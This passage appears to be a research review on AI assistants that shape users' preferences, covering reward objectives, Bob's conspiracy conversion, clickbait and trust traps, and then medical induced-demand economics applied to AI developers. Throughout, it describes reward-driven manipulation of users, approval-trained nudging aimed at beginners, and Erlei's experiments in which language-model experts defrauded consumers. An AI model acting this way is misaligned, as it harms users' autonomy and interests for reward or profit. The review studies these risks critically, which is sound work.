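The worker starts out demanding. If the assistant plans for one session, correcting is best because it earns 5, while persuading earns 0. If it plans for two, correcting twice earns 5 + 5 = 10, while persuading first and then correcting earns 0 + 25 = 25. Over ten sessions, the best plan is to persuade nine times and then correct once, which earns 0 + (8 × 20) + 25 = 185 but gives the worker only one corrected report out of ten. Correcting every time earns 50.

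However, the worker prefers corrections in both moods. A demanding worker would give 10 points to the plan of correcting in both sessions and 5 to the plan that starts with persuasion. An easy-going worker would give them 50 and 45. Real-time reward favours persuasion because it adds a demanding worker's score for one session to an easy-going worker's score for the next.

The higher total could mean that the easy-going worker is happier, or only that this worker is more generous with points. Comparing 5 points with 25 therefore runs into the same problem as comparing tastes before and after an advertising campaign. Carroll and colleagues think the system should respect a judgement that the person holds in every cognitive state.

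Including θ in the state of an ordinary MDP doesn't remove the need to choose an objective. Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary MDP can represent an objective once someone has chosen it, provided that each state includes the full history.

### Planning horizons

The assistant that planned for one session behaved well, and some researchers have recommended short horizons for this reason. Whether they help depends on how soon the influence raises total reward. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a feed can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob initially gives 10 points to a step without conspiracy theories and −100 to a step with them. Once converted, he gives 100 to a step with them. Converting him therefore scores 110 points lower than leaving him alone at the first step, but 90 points higher at each later step. By real-time reward, a feed that plans two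 steps ahead does best by leaving him alone (20 points against 0), but one that plans three steps ahead does best by converting him (100 against 30).

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two cognitive states, no randomness and permanent influence. If the system can get a higher long-run average reward after influencing the person than it could without influencing them, influence is the best plan for any long enough horizon. This is because the higher rewards over enough later steps will outweigh any initial loss of reward.

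A short planning horizon rules out influence that takes many steps to work, but it encourages influence that is rewarded immediately and does damage later. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces the reader's trust in the feed, so a system has a reason to avoid it only if it plans far enough ahead. YouTube experimented with longer horizons partly for this reason. However, lengthening the horizon to get rid of clickbait may make it worthwhile for the system to build up a compulsive habit in the user. In one case that Carroll and colleagues constructed, influencing the person is the best plan only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

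It can also be difficult to tell how far ahead a system plans. A recommender that picks one video at a time looks short-sighted, but it can end up with the plan a far-sighted system would choose. Under idealised assumptions, this happens if it picks the video it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session and the company keeps retraining it on the results of the previous version. The same could happen to an assistant if its developer repeatedly adjusted it to increase subscription renewals.

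### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare real-time reward with seven other objectives, treating each as a notion of aligning a system with a changing person. The table gives the best behaviour under each objective in three of their examples. In one, Bob has not yet become a conspiracy theorist. In another, Derek, whom they adapt from Parfit, has always wanted to be a poet but would hate being one. In the third, the news reader would click on clickbait now and trust the feed less afterwards.

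| Objective | Whose judgement scores a step | Bob | Derek | News reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that step | Convert him, if the horizon is 3 or more | Leave him alone | Show proper news until the last step, then clickbait |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Convert him | Push him into poetry | Show proper news |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Show clickbait |
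| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been at that step without the system | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Show clickbait |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, but the system must not alter how they change | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Show proper news |
| Myopic reward | The person at that step, with a horizon of 1 | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Show clickbait |
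| Privileged reward | The person in one chosen cognitive state | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | The person in every cognitive state they could reach | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Show proper news |

Final reward gives a system the most freedom to manipulate. If the feed converts Bob, only his opinion after the conversion counts, so converting him is the best plan even when the planning horizon is one step.

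Initial reward looks safer because a system can't raise its score by changing the user's preferences. But it can still do harm by giving people what they first asked for. Under this objective, an assistant would push Derek into poetry because he wanted it when he was young, and keep him there however miserable he later became. If Bob were a conspiracy theorist at the start, the feed would keep him that way and pull him back if he began to lose interest. Updating the objective later might not help, because by then Bob would ask for more of the same.

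Natural shifts reward evaluates the system by the preferences the person would have developed without it. Derek would have kept his ambition if left alone, so the assistant still pushes him into poetry. Constrained real-time reward forbids the system to influence the person at all. It does well in the table because doing nothing happens to be a good choice in all three examples, but it would also prevent a tutor from getting a student to enjoy mathematics.

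Myopic reward leads to clickbait and makes a system less capable. Privileged reward works if somebody picks a suitable cognitive state, such as Bob's original one, but the method doesn't specify how to find one. Even a sensible choice can go wrong, as it does if an assistant defers to Derek's preferences in the state where he wants to be a poet.

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised, is the most cautious. Let EU_θ(π) be the total score a person in cognitive state θ would expect to give to everything policy π does. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if, for every θ the person could reach, EU_θ(π) is at least as high as EU_θ for doing nothing. The system then picks a Pareto-efficient policy from this group, meaning that no other policy in the group scores higher under one θ without scoring lower under another. This extends Dixit and Norman's search for verdicts that hold under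 both old and new tastes.

ParetoUD permits some influence. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, but in every possible cognitive state would consider staying undecided the worst outcome, so an assistant may encourage either career. But ParetoUD rules out a policy if the person would object to it in even one cognitive state. This includes states the person would reach only if the system manipulated them, which seems a strange reason to withhold help. In many settings, the only policy ParetoUD permits is to do nothing.

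### What the comparison establishes

A final example suggests that the trouble goes beyond these eight objectives. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudge and would want it even when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give Diana the same scores as Bob, so any formula that uses only the scores and transitions gives the same result for both. Real-time reward favors influencing both, and ParetoUD favors influencing neither. Yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the feed to leave Bob alone.

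This is a strong argument against looking for one formula that works everywhere, but it depends on leaving facts out of the description. A fuller description might say that Diana had signed up for a trainer and that Bob had never asked for conspiracy theories. Christman's history standard relies on facts like these. Carroll and colleagues reply that designers will often be unable to include everything relevant. They also acknowledge that their model cannot directly express a person's wishes about how their own preferences should change.

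The eight counterexamples show that none of these objectives is safe as a general rule, but they don't prove that every possible objective fails. Carroll and colleagues say only that a straightforward solution may not exist. Because the examples use invented scores and assume that the system knows exactly how people change, they provide no evidence about how easily real people change or how often real systems influence them.

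It is also unclear which objective describes a chat assistant trained on human feedback. If each fragment of text counts as a step, the training resembles final reward, because a rater judges the answer after reading all of it. If each reply counts as a step, it resembles myopic reward. Carroll and colleagues offer these as loose comparisons that depend on several simplifying assumptions. In either case, the training rewards influence over the rater, who may not be the eventual user.

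### Controlling how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction, and they regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable. Their proposal, Constructive Alignment, treats alignment as a control problem, in which the system should help people while keeping its effect on their preferences within limits.

They divide a person's preferences into layers: momentary wants, practical goals, identity and values. Their model also separates beliefs from preferences, which the DR-MDP combines in θ, so it can distinguish teaching someone a fact from changing what they care about. And it separates the system's actions from the design of the interaction, such as how a menu frames the options, because designers control the design. The system tries to improve an estimate of the person's well-being, subject to five conditions:

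- Inner coherence: conflict between the layers, added up over time, stays below a limit.
- Reflective endorsement: at the end of the period, the person's dissatisfaction with how things went stays below a limit.
- Bounded influence: the person's preferences stay close to what they would have been under a baseline policy.
- Epistemic integrity: factual errors in the beliefs that feed into preferences are not expected to grow.
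- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the system is of what the person wants, the more it keeps their options open.

The charity worker's case suggests that several of these conditions are easy to meet. A worker who no longer cares about writing feels no conflict about leaving it to the assistant and will later approve of the change. Reflective endorsement therefore has the same weakness as final reward. The assistant may also never have said anything false. So most of the protection has to come from bounded influence.

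Whether the assistant meets that condition depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the worker's liking for ready-made drafts rises from 3 to 9 with the assistant. With a spell checker, it would have stayed at 3, so the gap is 6. With a colleague who wrote drafts on request, it would have reached 8, so the gap is 1. If the limit is 2, the assistant fails when compared with the spell checker and passes when compared with the colleague.

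The formula adds up the gap at every step and compares the sum with a fixed budget, so a lasting change keeps using up the budget even after it has stopped growing. With monthly steps, if a tutor permanently shifts a student's tastes by 1 point, that shift will use up a budget of 20 in twenty months. Kanwal and Tran add a limit meant to control the speed of change, but as written it caps the size of the gap at each moment, so it would allow a sudden jump to just below the cap.

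Kanwal and Tran's framework requires somebody to choose the baseline, the limits and the way to measure distance between preferences. They acknowledge this and consider it an advantage that the framework makes these choices visible. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when a person is already on a harmful path, such as addiction. Their paper is a sketch with no experiments, and it doesn't settle who should make the choices.

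### Assistants that hold people to their past values

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. Each assistant keeps an estimate of its user's values and updates it a little at every step. It also pulls the user's values towards that estimate, because people who rely on an assistant that reflects their past values tend to hold on to them. Meanwhile, the conditions of life change, and people adjust their values as they learn from experience.

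The main terms of the model show how an assistant can hold its user back without any attempt to manipulate. Suppose the values that suit current conditions move by v at each step, and a person closes a fraction w of the gap between those values and their own. The assistant closes a fraction λ of the gap between its picture and the user's values, and pulls the user back by a fraction α of that same gap. Leaving out social influence and random variation, the person ends up trailing behind current conditions by a steady distance of

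(v / w) × (1 + α / λ).

With v = 0.01 and w = 0.1, a person without an assistant trails by a distance of 0.1. An assistant with α = 0.3 and λ = 0.1 increases that distance to 0.4. If the assistant updates its picture three times as fast, the distance falls to 0.2. This fits the researchers' main finding, based on analysis and simulation, that assistants whose alignment does not adapt can lock people into outdated values.

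People in this model use an assistant more when its picture matches their values, whether or not those values still suit their circumstances. The researchers call the result a "trust trap". In the example, the assistant's picture is only 0.1 away from the user's values, so the user would keep relying on it while both fell behind the user's circumstances.

The model assumes that assistants pull on people's values, but no one has measured α. It also assumes that people benefit from holding the values that suit current conditions, although Tomašev and colleagues note that resisting social change can be a moral necessity. If AI companies had helped change the norm, as they might with ready-made drafts, someone who lagged behind it could be better off. However, the assistants in this model have nothing to sell. Carroll and colleagues likewise found problems in systems designed purely for the user's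 benefit, and they expect commercial incentives to add to those problems.

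## The economic model of a seller who shapes demand

Economists have long studied advisers who have something to sell. Their models predict when such an adviser will push hardest, and researchers can test these predictions.

### Credence goods

Most buyers know what a product will do for them, even if they don't know how to make it. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963) that medicine is different, because the doctor knows far more than the patient about what a treatment will do. Patients can't learn much from experience either, since few have the same severe illness many times. They therefore leave much of the choice to the doctor, and expect advice free of self-interest in return. Arrow thought doctors avoided advertising and open price competition because a doctor who visibly tried to maximise profit would lose the trust that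 patients were partly paying for.

Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, called such services credence goods. A credence good is one whose buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, whether they needed it. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, contrast it with petrol, whose qualities are well known, clothes, which people can inspect in the shop, and wine, which they can judge after drinking it. When a mechanic replaces an engine, the owner can see that the car runs, but it might have run just as well with the old engine and some added oil.

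Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, reduce the problem to four cases:

| | Client needs the cheap remedy | Client needs the expensive remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Client gets the cheap remedy | Problem solved | Problem remains: undertreatment |
| Client gets the expensive remedy | Problem solved, at needless cost: overtreatment | Problem solved |

A seller can also overcharge, by giving a client the cheap remedy the client needs but charging for the expensive one. The client is satisfied in three of the four cases and complains only about undertreatment.

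The bicycle company's owner is in a worse position than the driver. The tool undertreated the owner by giving poor technical advice, but the owner no longer counted technical advice and so had no complaint. A provider that can change what clients count as a solved problem can leave them satisfied in all four cases.

Clients could protect themselves by getting the diagnosis from someone who doesn't sell the remedy. This is often expensive, because diagnosis and repair share much of their work. A mechanic who has taken an engine apart to find the fault is already halfway through fixing it, and another garage would charge to start again. The law can separate the two jobs where they are easier to divide. Dulleck and Kerschbamer give the example of separating doctors from pharmacies, so that whoever prescribes a drug doesn't profit from selling it.

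Prices can also keep an expert honest. Suppose the cheap remedy costs the expert 2 and the expensive one 6, and the client can check which one the expert supplied. If the expert charges 3 and 9, the cheap remedy earns a margin of 1 and the expensive one a margin of 3, so the expert will tell every client that the problem is serious. If the expert charges 5 and 7, the cheap remedy earns more, so the expert will tell every client that the problem is minor. If the expert charges 4 and 8, both remedies earn a margin of 2, and the expert has no reason to lie. Clients who know the costs can see which price list removes the reason to lie, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that experts will choose to offer it under certain conditions, such as that clients are all alike and stay with whoever diagnosed them. Dulleck and Kerschbamer admit that expecting clients to know the expert's costs is a very strong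 assumption.

### How far a provider will push

In the inducement model, the provider can influence what the client wants, whereas in the credence-goods model the client only ever wants a working car. *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Section Delivery* (Gruber and Owings, 1994) adapts a model by McGuire and Pauly (1991) to study American obstetricians at a time when the birth rate was falling. The obstetrician cannot change the number of births, but can persuade mothers to have caesareans, which pay better and often take less time.

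What stops the obstetrician from recommending a caesarean to everyone is that inducing demand is unpleasant. Gruber and Owings mention conscience, and also the risk that a doctor with a reputation for overtreating will lose patients later. The doctor keeps inducing until

value of an extra unit of income × extra income from inducing a little more = extra discomfort from inducing a little more.

An invented example makes this concrete. A provider has B clients and chooses a degree of inducement, i, where zero means giving each client completely loyal advice. Each client brings in 10 for the basic service, plus 5i for extras that the provider talks them into. After fixed costs F, such as rent, the provider's income is

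Y = B(10 + 5i) − F.

Suppose the provider's utility is ln(Y) − i². The logarithm makes an extra unit of income worth 1/Y, so money matters less to a richer provider. The i² makes inducement more unpleasant the further it goes. Raising i slightly brings in extra income at a rate of 5B, which is worth 5B/Y, and adds discomfort at a rate of 2i. The provider stops where

5B / Y = 2i,

or, after substituting for Y,

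10i² + (20 − 2F/B)i − 5 = 0.

With 100 clients and fixed costs of 500, i is about 0.37 and income is 683. The table shows how i responds when one thing changes at a time.

| Change | Degree of inducement, i |
|---|---|
| None (100 clients, fixed costs of 500) | 0.37 |
| Clients fall to 80 | 0.43 |
| Basic fee falls from 10 to 9 | 0.41 |
| Pay for extras falls from 5 to 4 | 0.32 |
| Both rates of pay fall by 10% | 0.39 |
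| Inducement becomes twice as unpleasant (2i²) | 0.21 |

### When income falls

Losing 20 clients leaves fewer people to sell extras to, so the return from inducement falls by 20%. But the rent stays the same, so income would fall by 35% if i did not change, and each unit of money would then be worth 53% more to the provider. This increase in the value of money outweighs the lower return, so i rises to 0.43. Economists call this tendency to induce more when income falls the income effect.

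The extra inducement recovers only about a tenth of the lost income. Some economists have suggested that doctors aim for a target income and induce as much demand as they need to reach it. This provider would have to raise i to about 0.96 to get back to 683. McGuire and Pauly's model includes this behaviour as an extreme case with very strong income effects. In a 2000 review of the evidence, McGuire concluded that researchers could reject the target-income hypothesis.

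Suppose the provider has no fixed costs. A 20% loss of clients then lowers its income by 20%, which makes each unit of money worth 25% more to it. Since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, the two effects cancel, and i stays at about 0.22 however many clients there are. A researcher would see no change in how the provider treated its remaining clients, even though about a tenth of its income comes from inducement both before and after the loss.

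A null response to an income shock does not show that inducement is absent, because it can also occur when the provider values every unit of money equally, however rich or poor it is. In McGuire and Pauly's model, such a provider simply maximises profit, which is the opposite extreme from pursuing a target income. Hirth and Chernew (1999) explain in *The Physician Labor Market in a Managed Care-Dominated Environment* that such doctors may already be inducing demand, but do not induce more when fees fall.

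The result also depends on what the provider finds unpleasant. In the example, as in Hirth and Chernew's model, the discomfort depends on how the provider treats each client. In Gruber and Owings's model it depends on the total amount of inducement across all clients, so a doctor with fewer patients can push each of them harder for the same discomfort. Applying this assumption to the example, by replacing i² with (Bi/100)², makes no difference at 100 clients. But when the number of clients falls to 80, i now rises from 0.22 to 0.33, even without fixed costs. Nobody can observe the discomfort directly, so a researcher who finds no response cannot easily tell which version applies.

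An increase in supply after a fall in income is more informative. According to Johnson, profit-maximising sellers who face fully informed buyers do not change how much they supply when their income falls. If a provider loses income for reasons unrelated to what clients need, and then supplies them with more of the profitable service, inducement is a plausible explanation.

### When fees change

A fee cut also lowers income, which encourages inducement. But if it applies to the service the provider is pushing, it makes pushing that service less worthwhile. The substitution effect is a provider's shift towards services whose relative pay has risen. In the table, cutting the basic fee raises inducement, because the provider is poorer and extras pay as well as before. Cutting the pay for extras lowers inducement. Cutting both by 10% raises it slightly because of the fixed costs; without them,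 i would not change.

The model therefore allows the quantity of a service to rise or fall when its own fee falls, but it predicts an increase in the provider's other services. If an insurer pays less for knee operations, a surgeon who induces demand has less income and relatively more to gain from hip operations. Both effects give the surgeon a reason to perform more hip operations.

But a surgeon whose patients know everything might do the same. Johnson, following McGuire, notes that such a surgeon can make take-it-or-leave-it offers, because patients cannot resell treatment to one another. Suppose a patient values five physiotherapy sessions at 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20, and each costs 55. A patient who could choose the number would buy three. If the clinic offers only five or none, the patient will take all five, because together they are worth 300 and cost 275. If the patient's insurer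 also pays the clinic a supplement for each session, the clinic will want to sell as many as it can. If the insurer then moves the supplement to another treatment, the clinic may offer only two sessions and use the time saved for the treatment that now pays better.

The patient has gone from five sessions to two without changing their mind. A researcher who saw only the fees and the number of sessions might conclude that the clinic had talked patients into physiotherapy and then stopped. From relative fees, the researcher can infer that a provider responds to money, and so is not a perfectly loyal adviser, but not that the provider changed what anyone wanted.

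Another difficulty, Gruber and Owings point out, is that when patients pay part of the fee themselves, a lower fee may simply lead them to buy more, as a lower price does with most goods.

### When the client knows more

Clients who understand their own needs are harder to influence. In the table, making inducement twice as unpleasant cuts it from 0.37 to 0.21. Johnson and Rehavi (2016) explain why more fully in *Physicians Treating Physicians*. In their model, each patient's need for a caesarean is a number, z, and the operation is best for the patient's health when z is at least a threshold, z*. Performing one earns the doctor an extra profit of π. The doctor thinks there is a probability p that the patient knows z. An informed patient refuses bad advice and resents it, while an uninformed patient does whatever the doctor recommends.

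In the simplest version, a patient's resentment is proportional to how wrong the advice is, and good advice pleases in the same proportion. The doctor then recommends a caesarean whenever

z ≥ z* − π(1 − p) / 2p.

If π is 1 and the patient is 80% likely to be informed, the doctor's cut-off is 0.125 below the right one. At 50% it is 0.5 below, and at 20% it is 2 below. If the patient is certain to be informed, the doctor gives the right advice.

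If the doctor earns less from a caesarean than from a normal birth, π is negative and the error reverses, so uninformed patients get too few caesareans. Informed patients should therefore get less of a profitable treatment than uninformed patients, and more of an unprofitable one. This prediction is more distinctive than a simple difference between the groups, because if informed patients generally disliked surgery, they would have fewer caesareans under both payment systems. If all patients were fully informed, the doctor would have no reason to treat the two groups differently, so differences in patients' knowledge provide a more direct test for inducement than differences in fees.

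### Applying the model to AI

An AI assistant often diagnoses what the user needs. It told the bicycle company's owner what a customer-service tool should do, and it could tell the charity worker that a report needs rewriting. Much of what assistants produce is not a credence good, because users can check it. A programmer, for example, can run the code and see whether it crashes. Advice about what to want, how much help to get or which product to buy is much harder to check afterwards.

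The assistant has no income, so Y in the model is its developer's income. Different sources of income would reward different kinds of influence, and most of these sources have a medical counterpart in Johnson's review.

| How the developer gains | Medical counterpart | What the developer would gain from encouraging |
|---|---|---|
| Charges for each use | A fee for each service | Longer answers, more requests and a larger model than the task needs |
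| Flat subscription | A fixed payment per patient | Renewals and upgrades, with as little computing per request as users will accept |
| Advertising, or sales of its own products | A doctor who owns the scanning clinic | Wants that the advertiser or the developer can meet |
| Lower legal liability | Defensive medicine | A preference for caution and referrals, whether or not they help |

These payment schemes can also produce all three abuses in the credence-goods model. A customer who pays by use might get a long analysis of a question that needed a one-line answer, which is overtreatment. A subscriber with a hard legal question might get a quick answer from a cheap model, which is undertreatment. A developer that bills for its best model while running a smaller one is overcharging. To spot any of these, users would need to know which model answered and what it cost to run.

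A developer might hold back from shaping demand because its staff dislike manipulating people, as doctors do, or because users can leave. In Hirth and Chernew's model, patients go elsewhere when a doctor becomes too aggressive, so beyond some point pushing harder loses more business than it gains. A second opinion is much easier to get on an AI assistant's advice than on a garage's, because a user could put the same question to a rival assistant in a minute. But users leave only if they notice something wrong, and they may not notice if their criteria have changed. Switching also becomes harder once an assistant has six months of someone's reports and habits on file.

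A developer can also promise good behaviour in a published policy. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) reports credence-goods experiments in which language models or people played the experts. The experts' costs were 2 and 6, as in the price example. In games between models, the experts consistently tried to defraud consumers, and no trade succeeded unless a liability rule protected consumers. Writing concern for others into the experts' objectives reduced the fraud. In other games, human experts could delegate to a model and choose its objective, and many chose one that favoured both sides' total gains over pure self-interest. When consumers could see the objectives, these experts won business from the selfish ones, and the market worked much better than when the objectives were hidden.

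That result gives some support to published policies, but consumers in Erlei's experiments could rely on the disclosures they saw. Erlei suggests that outside the laboratory, some regulation may be necessary to make such disclosures credible. The experiments also concern fraud rather than preference shaping, because the rules fixed how much each consumer gained from having their problem solved.

### Inducement without a motive

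Training on approval could make an assistant behave like an inducing doctor even if nobody at the developer intends it and the assistant neither wants money nor knows that it is influencing anyone. Suppose answers that nudge users towards easily met criteria get better ratings, up to the point where the nudging becomes annoying. Let i now stand for the strength of the nudge, and suppose the average rating is 6 + 4i − 4i². Training that optimizes only for the rating will tend towards i = 0.5, where the average rating peaks at 7.

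This resembles a case that Hirth and Chernew consider, in which doctors feel no discomfort about inducing demand. Such doctors can keep inducing it until patients' resistance cancels the gain, whereas doctors who feel discomfort stop earlier. A developer could imitate the effect of that discomfort by subtracting a penalty from the rating during training. In the example, a penalty of 4i² would halve the nudge to 0.25 and lower the average rating only to 6.75. But to apply the penalty, the developer would have to measure i, which can't be inferred from the ratings.

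An assistant trained this way may also treat informed and uninformed users differently. The doctor in Johnson and Rehavi's model has to guess from a patient's background whether the patient is informed, while an assistant can judge from what the user writes. If experts rate a nudge poorly and beginners rate it well, training could produce an assistant that nudges only people who write like beginners.

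The income prediction applies less well to AI developers. A bad quarter for the developer does not change a trained model's behavior until somebody retrains it, changes its instructions or redesigns the product. The developer may not make any of these changes. The income effect assumes that money matters more to someone who has less of it, which is reasonable for a doctor with a mortgage. A company that values every dollar equally has no income effect, and may already be inducing as much demand as it profitably can. Large fixed costs do not change this by themselves, though a company close to bankruptcy might behave more like the doctor.

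The model also assumes that the client has a need that good information would reveal. The obstetrician's patient wants a safe birth throughout, and z* marks the point at which a caesarean becomes the better way to get one. The bicycle company's case partly fits, because the owner could find out whether regular customers are leaving. But for a charity worker who has stopped caring about writing, there may be no equivalent of z*. The model can still describe what the developer gains from that change, but not how much drafting the worker needs.

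## Natural experiments that change doctors' incomes and fees

In the economic model, doctors who lose income often push profitable treatments harder. To test this, researchers need doctors whose incomes changed for reasons unrelated to their patients' health. Economists can't cut doctors' pay at random, so they look for natural experiments, outside events that have much the same effect. A natural experiment is useful only if the study has a good identification strategy, a way to separate one cause from others that would produce the same data. Early studies of induced demand had weak identification strategies, and later researchers designed theirs largely to avoid the earlier mistakes.

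### More surgeons, more operations

If an area gains surgeons but illness doesn't increase, each surgeon has fewer patients and a lower income. We would then expect surgeons who can influence demand to recommend more operations. In *The Supply of Surgeons and the Demand for Operations*, Fuchs (1978) looked for this pattern in 22 areas covering the United States, using household surveys from 1963 and 1970.

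Surgeons may move to places where people already want operations. Fuchs addressed this problem with a method called two-stage least squares. He first predicted how many surgeons each area would have from features that make a place attractive to live in, such as whether it was metropolitan and how much its hotels earned per resident. Areas with higher hotel earnings tended to have more surgeons. He then compared the predicted numbers of surgeons, instead of the real ones, with the number of operations. If hotel earnings affect operations only by attracting surgeons, a link between predicted surgeons and operations must mean that having more surgeons leads to more operations.

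In 1970, the average area had about 30 surgeons and 5,600 operations a year for every 100,000 people. Each extra surgeon was associated with about 50 more operations, so areas with 10% more surgeons had about 3% more operations. A backlog of patients probably doesn't explain the difference, because the average surgeon did 150 to 200 operations a year and surgeons considered 400 to 500 a full workload. Areas with more surgeons also had a less urgent mix of operations, as rated by doctors. Fees seemed to be higher in those areas too, although prices usually fall when supply grows. But Fuchs had only 11 regions for that comparison, and the estimate was very imprecise.

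A later study by Cromwell and Mitchell, which Johnson reviews, used more data and smaller areas and found an increase of only 1.3% in elective surgery. Both studies depend on the doubtful assumption about hotels and similar features. A prosperous, pleasant area may attract surgeons and also have residents with better insurance. Gruber and Owings suggest that the share of the bill patients pay could differ between areas in this way. Patients who pay less would have more operations regardless of how their surgeons behaved.

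### The placebo test on births

Dranove and Wehner (1994), in *Physician-Induced Demand for Childbirths*, ran a placebo test of the two-step method by applying it to the number of births, where there should be no effect. An obstetrician can influence how a woman gives birth but has almost no influence over whether she becomes pregnant. Yet the method indicated that extra obstetricians led to extra births.

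Dranove and Wehner traced this result to at least two faults. One was in the first step, which needs something that attracts doctors to an area without affecting demand there. If young families and obstetricians like the same suburbs, for example, the predicted number of obstetricians will partly reflect the number of young families.

The method also did not deal properly with patients who cross borders. Suppose two neighbouring counties each have 1,000 pregnant residents, but one has 15 obstetricians and the other has 5. If 200 women travel to the county with more obstetricians to give birth, its hospitals will record 1,200 births and the other county's will record 800. Anyone comparing the hospital records might wrongly conclude that having more obstetricians leads women to have more babies.

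Fuchs avoided this mistake by counting operations according to where patients lived. But he estimated that people living outside metropolitan areas had about 30% of their operations in one, so the surgeons who advised them were often not local. Surgeons may well have created some of the demand in his data, but the same method would probably have given a positive result even if they hadn't, so nobody can tell how much of the 3% is real.

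### Falling fertility as an income shock

Gruber and Owings looked for a change in obstetricians' income that didn't result from where they chose to work. Obstetricians earned about half their income from births, and American births per head of population fell by 13.5% between 1970 and 1982. In the late 1970s, a caesarean paid about 40% more than a normal delivery. The share of births by caesarean more than tripled between 1970 and 1982, from 5.5%.

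The two national trends are weak evidence on their own, because hospitals were also adopting electronic monitors that detect distress in the baby, and obstetricians were increasingly worried about lawsuits. Gruber and Owings therefore used records of more than 250,000 births to test whether caesareans rose most in the states where fertility fell most. In North Carolina, fertility fell until 1976 and then levelled off. In Kansas it fell faster, but by 1982 it had risen above its 1970 level. Comparing each state with itself over time removes the influence of anything permanent about the state, such as its climate, and adjusting for the national trend removes changes that affected every state equally.

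A 10% fall in fertility was associated with a 0.97 percentage point rise in the caesarean rate. For a typical obstetrician with 168 deliveries a year, that is between one and two extra caesareans. At 1989 prices, these would have brought in about $940, while the fall in births would have cost the obstetrician nearly $10,000. The extra caesareans therefore recovered about a tenth of the loss, though obstetricians may have recovered more through other services. Falling fertility explains about 16% of the rise in first-time caesareans between 1970 and 1982. The figure is 32% if the growing number of obstetricians is also treated as an outside shock, but that assumption is more doubtful because obstetricians choose where to work.

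Gruber and Owings tested whether caesareans rose because women with low-risk pregnancies were the ones having fewer children, which would have left a larger share of births needing the operation. Adding each state's figures for birthweight, newborn deaths and first births barely altered their result. A 10% fall in fertility went with a rise of 1.15 percentage points in the caesarean rate among privately insured mothers, whose caesareans paid doctors best, but only 0.65 points among uninsured mothers, who often could not pay the full bill. The gap is imprecise, but it's in the direction we would expect if doctors had a financial motive.

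Medical notes may be an unreliable measure of need. In the same records, doctors diagnosed distress in the baby or mother more often as fertility fell. The births may have become riskier, or doctors may have needed a diagnosis to justify the operation. In the second case, a researcher who compared caesareans with recorded diagnoses would have found nothing wrong, because the doctors had changed both.

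The hospital records show which mothers had caesareans, but not whether their doctors persuaded them, gave them no choice or agreed to their requests. Gruber and Owings provide good evidence that money affected treatment, but we would have to infer that it did so by changing what mothers wanted.

### Fee cuts that led to more treatment

Fertility changes slowly, but a government can cut fees quickly. Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, has done so several times, and because it covers so many patients, the cuts can take away a large share of a doctor's income. The income effect of a cut encourages doctors to treat more, while the substitution effect encourages them to treat less, so treatment could rise or fall.

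An early study by Thomas Rice used a change in Colorado that lowered Medicare's fees in Denver and raised them in the surrounding areas. According to Johnson, a 10% cut led to 6.1% more medical services and 2.7% more surgery. But patients' out-of-pocket costs may also have changed, and Rice had too few years of data to check whether trends in care already differed between Denver and the surrounding areas.

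Winnie Yip's study of heart surgeons was better protected against the first problem. A 1987 law cut Medicare's fees for bypass operations, and Yip followed 232 surgeons in New York and Washington State from 1987 to 1989. *Doctors sometimes compensate for Medicare fee cuts by increasing volume*, a summary of the results by the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research, reports that the surgeons did more bypasses and more complex ones, often bypassing four blood vessels instead of three. They recovered about 70% of their lost income this way. Medicare's administrators had assumed that doctors would recover 50%.

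Operations increased for both private and Medicare patients, which helps to rule out two other explanations. A lower fee might have made Medicare patients more willing to have surgery, since they often pay part of the bill, but that would not explain the increase among private patients, whose fees were not cut. And if surgeons had only been shifting to better-paid work, they would have done fewer Medicare operations. Johnson adds that the surgeons who lost the most income increased their operations the most. But the data cover only two years, so those surgeons' practices may already have been growing faster.

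A 2005 reform of Medicare's payments for cancer drugs let researchers time doctors' responses much more precisely. American cancer doctors buy many chemotherapy drugs, give them to patients in their offices and bill Medicare. In 2004, Medicare paid on average 22% more than the drugs cost. From January 2005 it paid only 6% more. Jacobson, Chang and colleagues (2013) note in *Physician Agency and Competition* that these markups had provided more than half of the doctors' reported net income.

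*Expect the Unexpected?* (2010), Jacobson and Newhouse's essay for NIHCM, covers more than 222,000 patients with newly diagnosed lung cancer. The share who received chemotherapy within a month of diagnosis rose from 16.5% before the reform to 18.9% afterwards, although some people had feared that doctors would stop treating Medicare patients. The rate rose abruptly at the time of the reform, and almost entirely in doctors' offices. Hospital outpatient clinics did not come under the new payment rules until 2006.

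Doctors also changed which drugs they used. They gave less carboplatin and paclitaxel, which had become much less profitable, and somewhat more docetaxel, an expensive drug. A fixed percentage is worth more on an expensive drug, since 6% of a $2,000 dose is $120 and 6% of a $200 dose is $12. So the income effect seems to have increased the number of patients treated, while the substitution effect changed which drugs they received.

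Jacobson and colleagues found that these extra treatments helped patients. The likelihood of dying within three, six or nine months of diagnosis fell by 2–3%, and survival improved more in states where treatment had increased more. They suggest that doctors had been undertreating older patients. If so, this may not be induced demand in McGuire's sense, though the doctors still seem to have needed a pay cut before they offered these patients a treatment that helped. The finding is a good reason not to assume that a response to money harms the client.

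### The opposite result for Medicaid

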